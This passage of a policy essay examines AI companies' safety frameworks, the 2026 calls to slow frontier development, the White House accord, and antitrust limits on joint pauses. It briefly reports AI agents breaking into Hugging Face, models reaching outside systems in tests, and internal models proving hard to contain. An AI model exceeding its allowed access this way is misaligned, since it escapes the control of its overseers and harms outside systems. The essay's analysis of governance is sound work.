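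The company can still choose to pause, and a revision in April 2026 made this explicit. If it wants to go ahead with a risky model mainly because others are just as dangerous, its board and a separate trust that helps oversee the company must approve. It must also publish its reasoning, including how its safeguards compare with its competitors'. These rules make it harder for the company to quietly use competitors as an excuse, but they don't prevent the release.

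Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published in April, calls the safety of frontier models "a global public good" and notes that some safeguards benefit society much less unless every relevant company adopts them. When Google DeepMind decides whether a model that could be misused is safe enough to release, it may consider what other companies offer. The framework states that if similar models have few safeguards, "the marginal risk added by our external deployment is likely low." The company may also accept security for model weights that only matches what others apply to similar models, whereas OpenAI's clause requires it to keep its safeguards stronger than the careless rival's.

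An independent commentary, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, considered the new version an improvement overall, partly because it added lower thresholds that can trigger safeguards earlier. But it criticised the framework for relying on the company's own judgement with little outside accountability. That criticism applies especially to comparisons with rivals, because a company that wants to release a model also judges how dangerous their models are.

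### Promises missed, loosened and kept

Anthropic has published more than most companies about its own lapses. In October 2024 it reported that it had finished one round of tests three days late, and that some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. According to its history of changes to the policy (Anthropic 2026), the company considered the risk minimal. The revised policy extended the interval between tests from three months to six. Anthropic said this would prevent rushed work, which is plausible after a delay of three days, although the company was extending a deadline it had itself missed.

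In May 2025 Anthropic introduced stronger safeguards for models that might help people make biological or chemical weapons. The same month, it narrowed the accompanying security standard, which no longer required the company to protect model weights against sophisticated insiders. It argued that few employees could steal a model, and that people seeking such weapons were more likely to trick a model into helping them than to steal it. The argument may be right, but an outside inspector would have been better placed to judge it than the company that had to meet the standard.

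OpenAI both loosened and tightened its framework in April 2025. It stopped treating persuasion, such as political manipulation, as one of the dangers that could block a release, saying this did not fit its definition of severe harm and needed society-wide solutions. It also made self-improving AI a separate category and promised to publish more about its safeguards. The Decoder noted that the update came shortly after reports that the company had significantly shortened its safety reviews.

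The strictest rule in OpenAI's framework requires the company to halt development of a model with "Critical" abilities until it has specified adequate safeguards. The rule had no practical effect until September 2026, when, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, a model reached that level in cybersecurity. Two weeks earlier, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) had reported that the company was rewriting the framework.

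Anthropic has also kept some promises that went beyond its policy. When it released Claude Opus 4.5, it promised to report on the sabotage risk of any clearly more capable model, because it was becoming difficult to rule out that its models had crossed an important threshold. It published such a report on the next model in February 2026. Later that year, it met a goal for finding weaknesses in its biological-weapons safeguards nearly three months early, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, though the company set that goal and judged the result itself.

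### A race to the top

Anthropic hoped that its policy would start a "race to the top", in which companies compete to be safer and copy each other's best practices. Customers and employees might prefer a careful company. Once one company has built a safeguard, its rivals would also find it harder to dismiss as impractical. Voluntary practices could then become industry standards, and eventually law.

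OpenAI adopted a safety framework similar to Anthropic's within months, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. In the 2025 version of its framework, OpenAI acknowledges that its reports on models' abilities and safeguards parallel Anthropic's, and that it based its criteria for choosing which dangers to track partly on Meta's framework. Some companies also adopted software like Anthropic's to block help with biological weapons.

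Anthropic deserves only part of the credit for the spread of safety frameworks. METR had proposed them in 2023 before any company adopted one, and the British government had published guidance on them. The Seoul promises put further pressure on companies that had no framework. The evidence shows that safety practices spread, but competition to be the safest is only one possible reason.

The companies' safety frameworks also spread into law. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, describes the frameworks as a foundation for rules in California, New York and the EU. By May 2026 OpenAI (2026) had published a separate document to show how its practices fitted the new requirements in California and the EU. The voluntary promises seem to have given legislators a model to copy, whereas Maxwell and colleagues' theory of pre-emption would suggest that such promises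 make laws less likely. The laws began by requiring companies to publish frameworks, which the leading companies already did.

The race to the top has worked less well where safety is expensive. Anthropic reported that it could maintain its safeguards against biological weapons without help from others, but doubted that this would remain true as models became more powerful. On the lake, companies would need no agreement to install a filter that cost 2 and saved its owner 3, and one company's example might persuade the others. If the filter cost 10, installing it alone would not be worthwhile, even for a company that had seen it work.

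Companies can copy weaker promises too. OpenAI made its safeguards partly conditional on its rivals' in April 2025, and Anthropic gave up its promise to pause ten months later, citing its competitors. These changes don't prove that one company followed the other, since both faced the same market. The 2019 OpenAI paper warned that cooperation could break down like this if one company's loss of trust led others to stop cooperating. It also recommended that companies open their systems to more outside scrutiny, which would help them tell whether a rival was careless or just secretive.

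## The September 2026 calls to slow AI and the White House accord

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause because its competitors might not pause too. More than a thousand employees of AI companies made a similar argument on 28 July, when they signed a public statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development, in which AI does much of the work of building better AI (quoted in Willison, 2026).

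SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported 1,134 signatories on the first day, from companies including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta. According to Fortune (2026), the signatories included Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety.

That month, OpenAI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves) had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test. That summer, Anthropic and Meta also disclosed that their models had reached outside systems during tests (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

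The signatories wanted a way to slow down in case it became necessary, but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet, and the statement committed no company to doing so. They acknowledged that no company could realistically slow down alone under "intense competitive pressure", a situation that Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compared to a prisoner's dilemma. The next day OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that his company had helped with the wording and that he had discussed the need to slow down with White House officials.

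### Amodei's three steps

On 12 September Amodei called for AI development to slow immediately, giving two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). The first was that AI had been improving drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second was the attack on Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a group of agents that behaved as badly but were more capable could take over the entire internet.

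Amodei used "pacing" to mean that companies would take enough time to align their models, or make them reliably do what their developers intend, and that outsiders would confirm it. He did not propose to stop training. He thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about these dangers from them, but wrote that an extra year or two of alignment work could now greatly reduce the risk. He proposed three steps.

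| Step | What it involves | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Outsiders with employee-like access check that a company keeps its safety promises | Each company by itself |
| Democratic coordination | Common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress | Companies in democratic countries, with government support |
| Global coordination | Efforts to reach agreements with authoritarian governments and verify them | The US and other democracies |

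Anthropic committed to the first step immediately and called on governments to require it of other companies. But that step only lets outsiders watch the company, so Anthropic could keep its promise without slowing development. The second step would limit speed, but it needs rivals to agree and, because of competition law, governments to support it. That legal risk became real six days later, when chatbot subscribers sued four companies over their leaders' support for a slowdown.

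It makes sense to begin with evaluators because much of AI development is invisible to outsiders. Amodei called embedded evaluators the key step for verifying any commitment to pacing.

### What the other companies endorsed

Three of Amodei's most important competitors responded the same day (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns the AI developer formerly called xAI, replied within about an hour that "Dario is right." His response was the most surprising, since he had stayed out of earlier industry-wide calls for a slowdown. Altman then wrote that he agreed "that we need to pace the frontier". That evening Demis Hassabis, co-founder and chair of Google DeepMind, said the essay pointed towards "the right path forward" but that the details needed working through.

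Musk endorsed the essay in general terms, Altman endorsed its aim, and Hassabis endorsed its direction but reserved judgement on the details. In the statements Berkowitz quotes, none of them promised to slow his own company, accepted a specific limit or agreed to let evaluators in. Berkowitz's claim that the industry's leaders had "vowed to limit themselves" goes further than those statements, though he also questioned whether the leaders agreed on what "slow" meant.

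In an interview released that day, Altman did announce one decision, that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026. He said the company had too much safety work to do and could do it better as a private company. This may have spared OpenAI some pressure from shareholders, but a company can postpone a share sale and still develop models at full speed. By the end of the month, OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors.

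Talk alone greatly improved cooperation in Ostrom's laboratory games, where players could promise to keep a specific number of tokens out of the common pool. The AI companies had not yet settled on an equivalent promise, such as a maximum amount of computing power or a minimum time between models.

### Whether one company should slow down first

David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. He wrote that if they didn't, it would show they had only made "another bid for regulatory capture", an attempt to get rules that serve the companies.

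Slowing down alone achieves little. Suppose Anthropic is two months ahead of its nearest rival and stops for six months. The rival catches up after two months and carries on. The most advanced models then arrive only two months later than they would have, and a possibly less careful company builds them. Like a firm on the lake, Anthropic can reasonably ask for a common rule without acting as if one already existed.

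However, a company that did not want to slow down could make the same request, particularly if it expected the government to refuse. Sacks was right that a company gives up very little by calling for regulation. A company that gives something up by slowing down provides better evidence that it means what it says, even if the delay does little for safety.

The same arithmetic limits what the US can do without China. Suppose American companies would reach some dangerous level of capability in 12 months and Chinese companies in 21. The Americans could spend up to nine extra months on safety before losing their lead. Amodei accepted this limit and wrote that if American companies slowed down by more than their lead, projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party would "pull ahead". With a nine-month lead, the year or two he hoped for would require either Chinese cooperation or a larger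 lead. He also supports restrictions on exports to China. Sacks and others in Silicon Valley concluded instead that any slowdown would only help China catch up.

The limit still leaves room for a shorter slowdown. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wants much stricter safety measures than Anthropic's, but in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) he agrees with Amodei that the US has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions and that it has other ways to restrain China.

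### Self-interest and who should decide

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that Amodei is sincere but thinks his concern comes second to his commercial ambitions, writing that he was "not worried enough to delay going public." When Amodei asked everyone to slow down, Anthropic was winning the race, had made a profit for two quarters in a row, and was preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf argues that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic. For example, the government would make competitors adopt tests and audits that Anthropic already uses.

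Anthropic went public in November. In its leaked prospectus, the company warned investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). A market leader can gain from a slowdown that makes it harder for rivals to overtake it.

But a proposal can serve a company's interests and still be worth adopting, like the CFC limits that DuPont came to support. A better test is whether the rules would protect the public even where they hurt Anthropic, and some of Amodei's later proposals would. He opposes a federal law that would stop states from passing stricter rules in most areas, and he thinks companies that comply with the law should remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness. A company looking mainly for legal protection would probably have asked for the opposite.

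Karpf's deeper objection is to letting the industry shape its own regulation, even if its leaders mean well. He mentions a suggestion by Lina Khan, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission, that the agency could do much more to enforce the law and hold AI companies responsible for harm. The objection is strongest on the pace of development. If companies set the limit among themselves, they will consider how a delay would hurt them, but people outside the industry bear much of the risk.

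### The accord of 29 September

Seventeen days after Amodei's essay, President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, whose name uses the administration's new term for AI. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia. According to Mascellino, the accord calls for four layers of controls and audits.

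1. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use. It looks for risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and ensures that the models don't break into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of them and ensures that the company acts on what they find.

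The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices. None of the four layers limits how quickly a company may improve its models. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, and Trump called it "morally binding", so a company that ignored it would risk damage to its reputation but not a fine.

The accord includes outside audits from the start, whereas Responsible Care added compulsory ones only after about 15 years. But auditors can approve a company's controls without asking whether it should build its next model so soon. Responsible Care's audits similarly did not limit pollution.

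Trump presented the accord as proof that companies divided over safety could still govern themselves, and praised their "tremendous self-policing". He said he did not want to "stifle" a technology that he expects to outdo the Industrial Revolution. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president also favoured working with AI companies over regulating them. This approach is fast, since Congress could hardly have passed a law in 17 days. The companies also understand their own systems better than most officials do.

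However, the administration backed the accord with a weaker threat of regulation than the European Commission had used with the carmakers. The accord says it may eventually make sense to turn its measures into "laws or regulations", but Trump has resisted new safety rules and said that AI companies should police themselves. Congress was applying more pressure. Before the accord, some legislators had asked the House speaker to keep the House in session to deal with AI, and Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to force a pause. Berkowitz suggested that publicly putting safety first might be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms set by others.

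Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start". Sacks welcomed it as a sign that the companies were "accepting responsibility", although it did not commit them to the slowdown he had demanded 17 days earlier. On the day of the signing, OpenAI announced many products meant to make AI more capable and independent, including a personal assistant. The same day, as Basu notes, the New York Times reported that OpenAI's executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before its models began breaking into outside systems.

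International cooperation made less progress. Amodei thought the White House had taken a useful step by setting up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. But The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) shows that by early October the president was unwilling to go much further.

### Evaluators inside the company

Anthropic has since begun working with embedded evaluators, as it promised in September. Amodei had compared them to the government supervisors who work inside some banks. Karpf objects that the law requires those supervisors, and that banks listen to them because they fear large fines.

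Karpf also doubts that evaluators would stay independent. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. An evaluator who works alongside Anthropic's staff, does similar work and earns a fifth as much will eventually apply for a job there, and may not want to offend a future employer. If the company's backers pay evaluators more, the evaluators depend on those backers. He also cites another critic, SE Gyges, who argues that Anthropic can withdraw any authority over it held by METR, the nonprofit Amodei named as a possible evaluator.

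A METR report published in November gives these doubts some support, but it also shows what outside access can achieve. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) describes how METR analysed Anthropic's internal data over about 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October, and interviewed its staff. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and thought that help from AI explained much of the change.

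The finding was awkward for a company whose chief executive had just called for a slowdown, and it appeared shortly before the company's shares went on sale. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, although AI companies give it free access to their models. So an evaluator with no power to punish a company can still publish unwelcome findings about it.

However, the public could see only part of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information and removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could share its main conclusions about risk and disclose that Anthropic had removed information. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers move faster.

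That reason is plausible, and it raises a problem for any agreement on pacing. The details that would convince a rival that Anthropic had slowed down might also help the rival catch up. An evaluator who sees everything and publishes only a verdict could avoid this problem, but the rival would then have to trust an evaluator whose access depends on Anthropic.

### A proposed speed limit

On 30 November, less than two weeks after Anthropic's stock market debut, Amodei published a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). It set out five principles for a law on the most advanced models: compulsory risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing in general. Under his plan, government agencies could block the training or release of a model that reached certain levels of capability without matching improvements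 in safety.

The speed limit is his most specific proposal. After training a much more capable model, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the capabilities of later models. Anthropic has started a voluntary experiment with a 14-day wait, according to the TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws* (2026).

Suppose a company needs 120 days to build its next model with the help of its old one, but only 60 days with the help of a new one. If it has to wait 60 days before using the new model, it does half the work at the old speed in that time, then finishes the other half in 30 days. The next model therefore takes 90 days instead of 60.

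| Waiting period | Days to build the next model | Most models in a year, if each helps to build the next |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | No fixed limit |
| 14 days | 67 | 26 |
| 60 days | 90 | 6 |
| 90 days | 105 | 4 |

In this example, Anthropic's 14-day wait delays the next model by only a week. The last column matters more if AI eventually does nearly all of the research. Each model might then build its successor in days, and a waiting period would limit how many times that could happen in a year. A 14-day wait would still allow a very rapid series of improvements, whereas a 60-day wait would give researchers more time to study each model first. Companies could still improve their models during the wait with people and older AI, so the rule would not set the overall pace of progress.

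### What Anthropic has delayed

Anthropic also postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights from theft. Amodei said no security incident had caused the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if necessary. According to *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026), the start moved from November to January, and more than 100 technical employees switched to safety and security work.

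This is the kind of voluntary step Sacks had asked for, and Amodei called it "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The sacrifice may be smaller than a six-week delay suggests. Smaller-scale research continued, and Amodei expected it to make up some of the lost time, though "far from all". Anthropic also benefits commercially from protecting its weights from theft. Outsiders can't easily check the length of the delay, because only the company knew its original schedule.

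The delay is also small compared with the acceleration that METR found. If Anthropic worked at twice last year's speed but made no progress for six weeks, it would still achieve in a year what would have taken about 21 months at the old speed. Six weeks of security work could still prevent a theft, but development would remain much faster than it was in 2025.

Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic is still racing to build superintelligence while encouraging others to be careful, and that its example encourages them to race too. Amodei argues that safety practices spread better from a leading company. He asks recruits who joined because of a particular practice to tell the companies they turned down, and says those companies almost always become more interested in it. But the hope of recruiting better researchers is unlikely to persuade a company to give up months of progress. Mowshowitz also points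 out that a company in second place can set such an example, which Amodei partly accepts.

### Fewer releases and stronger internal models

Anthropic has also paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security can keep up, according to Eadicicco (2026) in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Such a pause protects the public from misuse of the newest models but doesn't necessarily slow research, because the company can still use those models itself.

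Axios reported on 24 November that many people at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest models. Both companies had internal models far more powerful than their public ones, and had found them hard to contain or control in tests. Some insiders thought they could solve the problem, while others wanted training to stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only.

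OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back, but added that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. The agents that broke into Hugging Face did so during a test, before any customer was involved. If companies release fewer models while their internal ones keep improving, the public will see signs of a slowdown that may not be happening.

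## Whether competition law allows companies to agree on restraint

A company can slow down on its own without breaking competition law, but it may break the law if it agrees with its rivals to do so. Suppose three AI companies each plan to release a better model in March, then agree to wait until September. Their customers have to use the older models for another six months, and no company loses business to the others by waiting. The companies may want time to run safety tests or to earn more from models they have already paid for. The agreement and its immediate effect on customers are the same either way, so authorities tend to treat it as a possible cartel. Brazil's competition authority took a similar view of the soy traders' joint refusal to buy.

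### What American law prohibits

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, which Congress passed in 1890, prohibits every "contract, combination ..., or conspiracy, in restraint of trade". Almost any business contract restrains somebody's trade, so courts apply the law only to unreasonable restraints, which they identify in two ways.

In most cases courts use the "rule of reason", weighing how much an agreement harms competition against how much it helps competition. Suppose two small companies share a laboratory to develop a medicine that neither could afford to develop alone. They no longer compete on that medicine, but patients get a product that would not otherwise exist, so a court would probably allow the agreement.

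Other agreements are illegal "per se", or in themselves. They include agreements between rivals to fix prices, divide up customers or limit output. A court asks only whether the companies made such an agreement, not why, because judges think these agreements are almost always harmful.

In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, Felstead (2026) warns that a court could treat a joint pause in AI development as a limit on output and therefore as illegal in itself. Courts have made exceptions where rivals must cooperate to have anything to sell. Sports teams, for example, have to agree on the rules of the game. AI companies would struggle to claim this exception because they already sell models without such an agreement.

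Even under the rule of reason, a court might refuse to consider safety. The leading case is *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society's code of ethics barred engineers from discussing fees with a client until the client had chosen an engineer. The society argued that price competition would lead to cheap, careless work and endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". It held that Congress had chosen competition, and that judges could not exempt an industry on the ground that competition there was dangerous, so it did not need to find that low bids were safe.

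AI companies may have a better case than the engineers, whose rule also protected their own fees. Felstead thinks judges might be more sympathetic to a closely monitored pause, because an AI catastrophe would mostly hurt people who had no part in any sale. But a company's lawyers have to advise it before any court has decided the question. Federal agencies, state governments and customers can all sue, and a company that loses to its customers has to pay them three times their losses.

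### What Europe allows

EU law also prohibits agreements that restrict competition, but it contains a written exception for some that do more good than harm. In 2023 the European Commission published guidelines on how the exception applies to sustainability agreements, such as a joint decision to stop using a polluting material. An agreement must meet four conditions to qualify for the exception.

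1. It has real benefits, and the companies can support them with evidence.
2. The restriction is necessary to achieve those benefits.
3. The people who buy the products get a fair share of the benefits, enough to make up for any harm to them.
4. The companies continue to compete in some important way.

The second condition can allow agreements that solve a commons problem. The guidelines accept that companies may need to act together if the first to act would bear costs that its rivals could avoid.

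The Commission had already allowed such an agreement in a decision published in 2000. The makers of nearly all the washing machines sold in Europe had agreed to stop producing the least efficient ones. Buyers lost some of the cheapest models, but they could expect to save more on electricity than the extra price of a better machine. The Commission also estimated that the benefits to society were more than seven times the extra cost.

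The third condition would be harder for many environmental agreements to meet. Suppose clothing companies agree to use cotton that needs less water, which adds €2 to the price of a shirt and protects a river on another continent. European buyers pay the €2 but don't use the river's water. The agreement fails the condition unless the companies can show that buyers value the river enough to pay for its protection. Under the guidelines, benefits to society as a whole count only if buyers make up a substantial part of the people who benefit.

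Companies that only want a common standard have an easier route. Under the guidelines' "soft safe harbour", the Commission is unlikely to object to a sustainability standard if any competitor can help write it and companies are free to ignore it or go beyond it. Companies may exchange only the sensitive information they need for the standard, and outsiders must be able to use it too. The standard must also not significantly raise prices or reduce quality, unless the companies' combined market share is 20% or less.

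A standard for testing AI models could meet most of these conditions, but Constantin (2026) points out in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* that the safe harbour covers only sustainability. The guidelines define sustainability broadly enough to include human rights and resilient infrastructure, so AI companies could argue that it also covers safety, though that argument would be new.

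A joint pause would have to satisfy the four general conditions. The third might be easier to meet than in the cotton example, because AI users would be among those hurt by a disaster. The first could be much harder, since the companies would need evidence of how much a delay reduces a risk that nobody can measure well. A short pause would more easily meet the fourth, because the guidelines allow companies to stop competing for a limited time if this doesn't affect competition afterwards.

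Companies can't get a binding answer in advance on whether their agreement is legal. As Constantin notes, the EU abolished individual exemptions in 2004, so companies must judge for themselves. The Commission can give informal guidance on new questions, but courts don't have to follow it.

### The carmakers who agreed not to clean too well

The German carmakers' case shows why authorities are suspicious when rivals meet to discuss the public good. Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group, which includes Audi and Porsche, held regular technical meetings about cleaning diesel exhaust. Their system sprayed a urea solution called AdBlue into the exhaust to turn harmful nitrogen oxides into nitrogen and water. Using more AdBlue could clean the exhaust more thoroughly, but it required a bigger tank or more frequent refills.

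Between 2009 and 2014, Volkswagen, BMW and Daimler agreed on the size of their cars' AdBlue tanks, how far a car should be able to travel between refills, and how much AdBlue it would use on average. In July 2021 the European Commission found that they had avoided competing to clean exhaust better than the law required, even though they had the technology to do so. It fined Volkswagen about €502 million and BMW about €373 million. Daimler avoided a fine of about €727 million because it had revealed the cartel.

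This was the first time the Commission had punished a cartel that limited only technical development, without fixing prices or dividing up customers. In the lake example, the equivalent would be firms agreeing to install the weakest filter the law allowed, so that none could attract customers with a better one.

The Commission objected to only part of the carmakers' cooperation on AdBlue systems. The same companies could lawfully agree on a standard shape for the tank opening and on the quality of the fluid, and could develop dosing software together.

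Talks about AI safety could similarly lead companies to do less testing. Companies might start by comparing methods for testing whether a model can help someone build a weapon, then discuss how long each of them plans to test before a release. If they all settle on two weeks, a company that would have tested for two months can stop at two weeks without seeming less careful than its rivals. An agreement to test for at least two weeks would be safer for the public than an agreement that two weeks is enough, though the companies might describe both as a safety standard.

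A joint pause is harder to classify than the carmakers' agreement, which limited the protection itself. A pause would give safety work more time by limiting how capable the companies' products become, but customers want more capable products.

### The coal case

In November 2024, Texas and other Republican-led states sued BlackRock, State Street and Vanguard, three asset managers that made climate pledges and own shares in competing coal companies. The states claim that the managers joined illegal agreements or pledges to restrict the supply of coal, according to the Alabama Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Marshall Forces Wall Street Giant to Pay 29.5 Million* (2026).

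Suppose an investor owns a tenth of each of five competing coal mines. If only one mine cuts production, customers buy from the other four, but if all five do, the price rises and every mine may earn more. The investor can therefore gain from a general cut that no mine would make by itself. The states say that the managers used their shares to bring about such a cut, and that this made energy more expensive.

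The managers asked the court to dismiss the case, calling the states' legal theories "half-baked and untested," according to Reuters' *BlackRock, Vanguard, State Street ask court to dismiss US antitrust lawsuit*. Judge Jeremy Kernodle mostly refused in August 2025, dismissing three of the 21 counts, Legal Newsline reported. He did not find that the managers had broken the law, because at that stage he had to assume that the states' allegations were true, as ESG Dive noted.

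The ruling matters for AI companies because the court found it plausible that the asset managers had coordinated, without requiring the states to produce a signed contract. According to the law firm Cleary Gottlieb's *Shareholder Engagement Considerations in light of Texas v. Blackrock* (2025), the court relied on allegations that the asset managers had joined climate groups, made similar public commitments, met the coal companies' executives and voted their shares in similar ways.

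Vanguard settled on 26 February 2026. It paid $29.5 million without admitting wrongdoing and agreed to keep its US businesses out of groups with climate-focused investment goals, ESG Dive reported. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Vanguard Settles on ESG* (2026) adds that Vanguard may no longer try to change a company's environmental or social conduct by threatening to sell its shares or vote against its directors. On the same day, the Net Zero Asset Managers initiative restarted without its promise to reach net zero by 2050 and without any of the largest US managers.

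BlackRock and State Street continued to fight the lawsuit. The NYU centre thinks they have a strong case, because coal production surely fell as renewable energy became cheaper, regardless of which groups investors had joined. That seems right about the overall decline, though the managers could still have contributed slightly to it. In May 2026 the two companies were still asking the judge to dismiss some of the claims. According to Law360, a legal news service, they argued that the link between their investments and household electricity prices ran through too many other markets.

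The case cost Vanguard $29.5 million and took away much of its influence over companies before any court had decided whether the alleged agreement existed. The banks that left their alliance had similar legal worries.

### Which kinds of AI cooperation are risky

According to *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025), most cooperation on AI safety would probably be lawful. In 2025, for example, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models, and neither agreed to sell less or delay a release. The legal risk grows as an agreement more directly affects what the companies sell and when they sell it.

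| Form of cooperation | Legal risk in the US | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing safety research and accident reports, or testing each other's public models | Low | Each company still decides what to sell |
| Writing a common safety standard | Low to medium | The standard could shut out smaller rivals or discourage extra care |
| Giving rivals access to unreleased models | Medium | A rival may learn about a company's plans and compete less hard |
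| Telling rivals about planned release dates or prices | High | Companies could coordinate without a formal agreement |
| Promising a shared auditor to pause if any company's model fails a test | High | One company's failed test stops another company's work |
| Signing a contract to pause together | Very high | A court may treat it as a limit on output |
| Agreeing on release dates or prices, or dividing up customers | Very high | Courts usually treat such agreements as illegal in themselves |

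Felstead bases his analysis of pauses on a scheme by the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. Under their scheme, developers test their models for dangerous abilities. If a model fails, its developer stops working on it. Other developers hear about the failure and stop working on similar models. They all resume once they have dealt with the danger.

The legal risk depends on what makes the companies stop. It is low if each company decides for itself, perhaps under public pressure, because there is no agreement, but severe if they sign a contract with one another. Companies could instead each sign a separate contract with the same auditor. Suppose the auditor finds that Google's model can help people make biological weapons and tells OpenAI, which has promised to stop work on similar models in that case. OpenAI then stops because of Google's result, even though the two companies have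 no contract with each other. Felstead thinks companies could defend this arrangement more easily than a direct contract, especially if the auditor is independent and the tests leave little room for judgement, but it remains risky.

Competition law therefore conflicts with much of what helps agreements last. The farmers of Valencia had clear rules, guards and fines. A pause with the same features would be more likely to hold, but the written rules, inspection reports and penalties would help a plaintiff prove that the companies had agreed. A vague promise that nobody checks would carry the least legal risk for the companies, but it would also be the easiest to break.

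OpenAI's charter, which Felstead quotes, shows the difference between a company deciding alone to hold back and agreeing with a competitor to do so. OpenAI promised that if a careful competitor came close to building human-level AI first, it would "stop competing with and start assisting" that competitor. OpenAI could decide on its own to stop competing, but the competitor would have to accept its help, and Felstead thinks the result might count as an illegal agreement to limit output.

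Existing laws protect some cooperation. A 1993 law guarantees that courts will judge joint research under the rule of reason, and companies that notify the government can limit damages to the actual harm. A 2015 law exempts the sharing of information about cyberattacks from competition law. Neither law would protect a joint pause. The 1993 law excludes agreements that restrict what members may sell. Felstead suggests amending it to permit temporary pauses in response to specific dangers, with outside review.

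### Whether AI companies need an exemption

In his September essay, Amodei asked the US government to help rivals talk to one another about safety. He wrote that the government need not take part but would have to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or a new law before starting to give the public more confidence, Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*.

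Both can be right, because they were talking about different steps. Altman also said that OpenAI would match Anthropic's promise to let in independent evaluators. Each company can do that on its own, so neither needs a waiver. They would need legal protection for the later step of agreeing on how fast to develop AI.

Only Congress, not the president, can fully exempt companies from competition law. The Justice Department can tell companies in a "business review letter" whether it is likely to challenge a plan, but states and customers can still sue. Official encouragement doesn't make an illegal agreement legal either. In 1940 the Supreme Court ruled that oil companies could not excuse price-fixing on the grounds that government officials had known about it and tacitly approved. The companies that signed the White House accord agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, and they can't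 rely on Trump's support alone if those meetings lead them to restrict competition.

Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, had proposed an antitrust exemption two months before Amodei's essay, in an amendment to the annual defence bill (Congressional Record, 2026). It would have allowed companies to share information about serious AI risks, such as weapons or loss of human control. They could also have coordinated a delay in developing or releasing AI, provided they first told the attorney general in writing about the specific risk and the planned restriction. A company that was sued would have had to prove that it had acted in good faith and only for safety. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the bill earlier in the year, but none had become law when Amodei asked for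 his waiver.

The amendment sensibly would have required the companies to explain themselves and carry the burden of proof. Its main weakness was that they would have had to notify the attorney general but not get approval. The notices would also have been exempt from disclosure, so the public might not have known why companies were holding back a product, or for how long.

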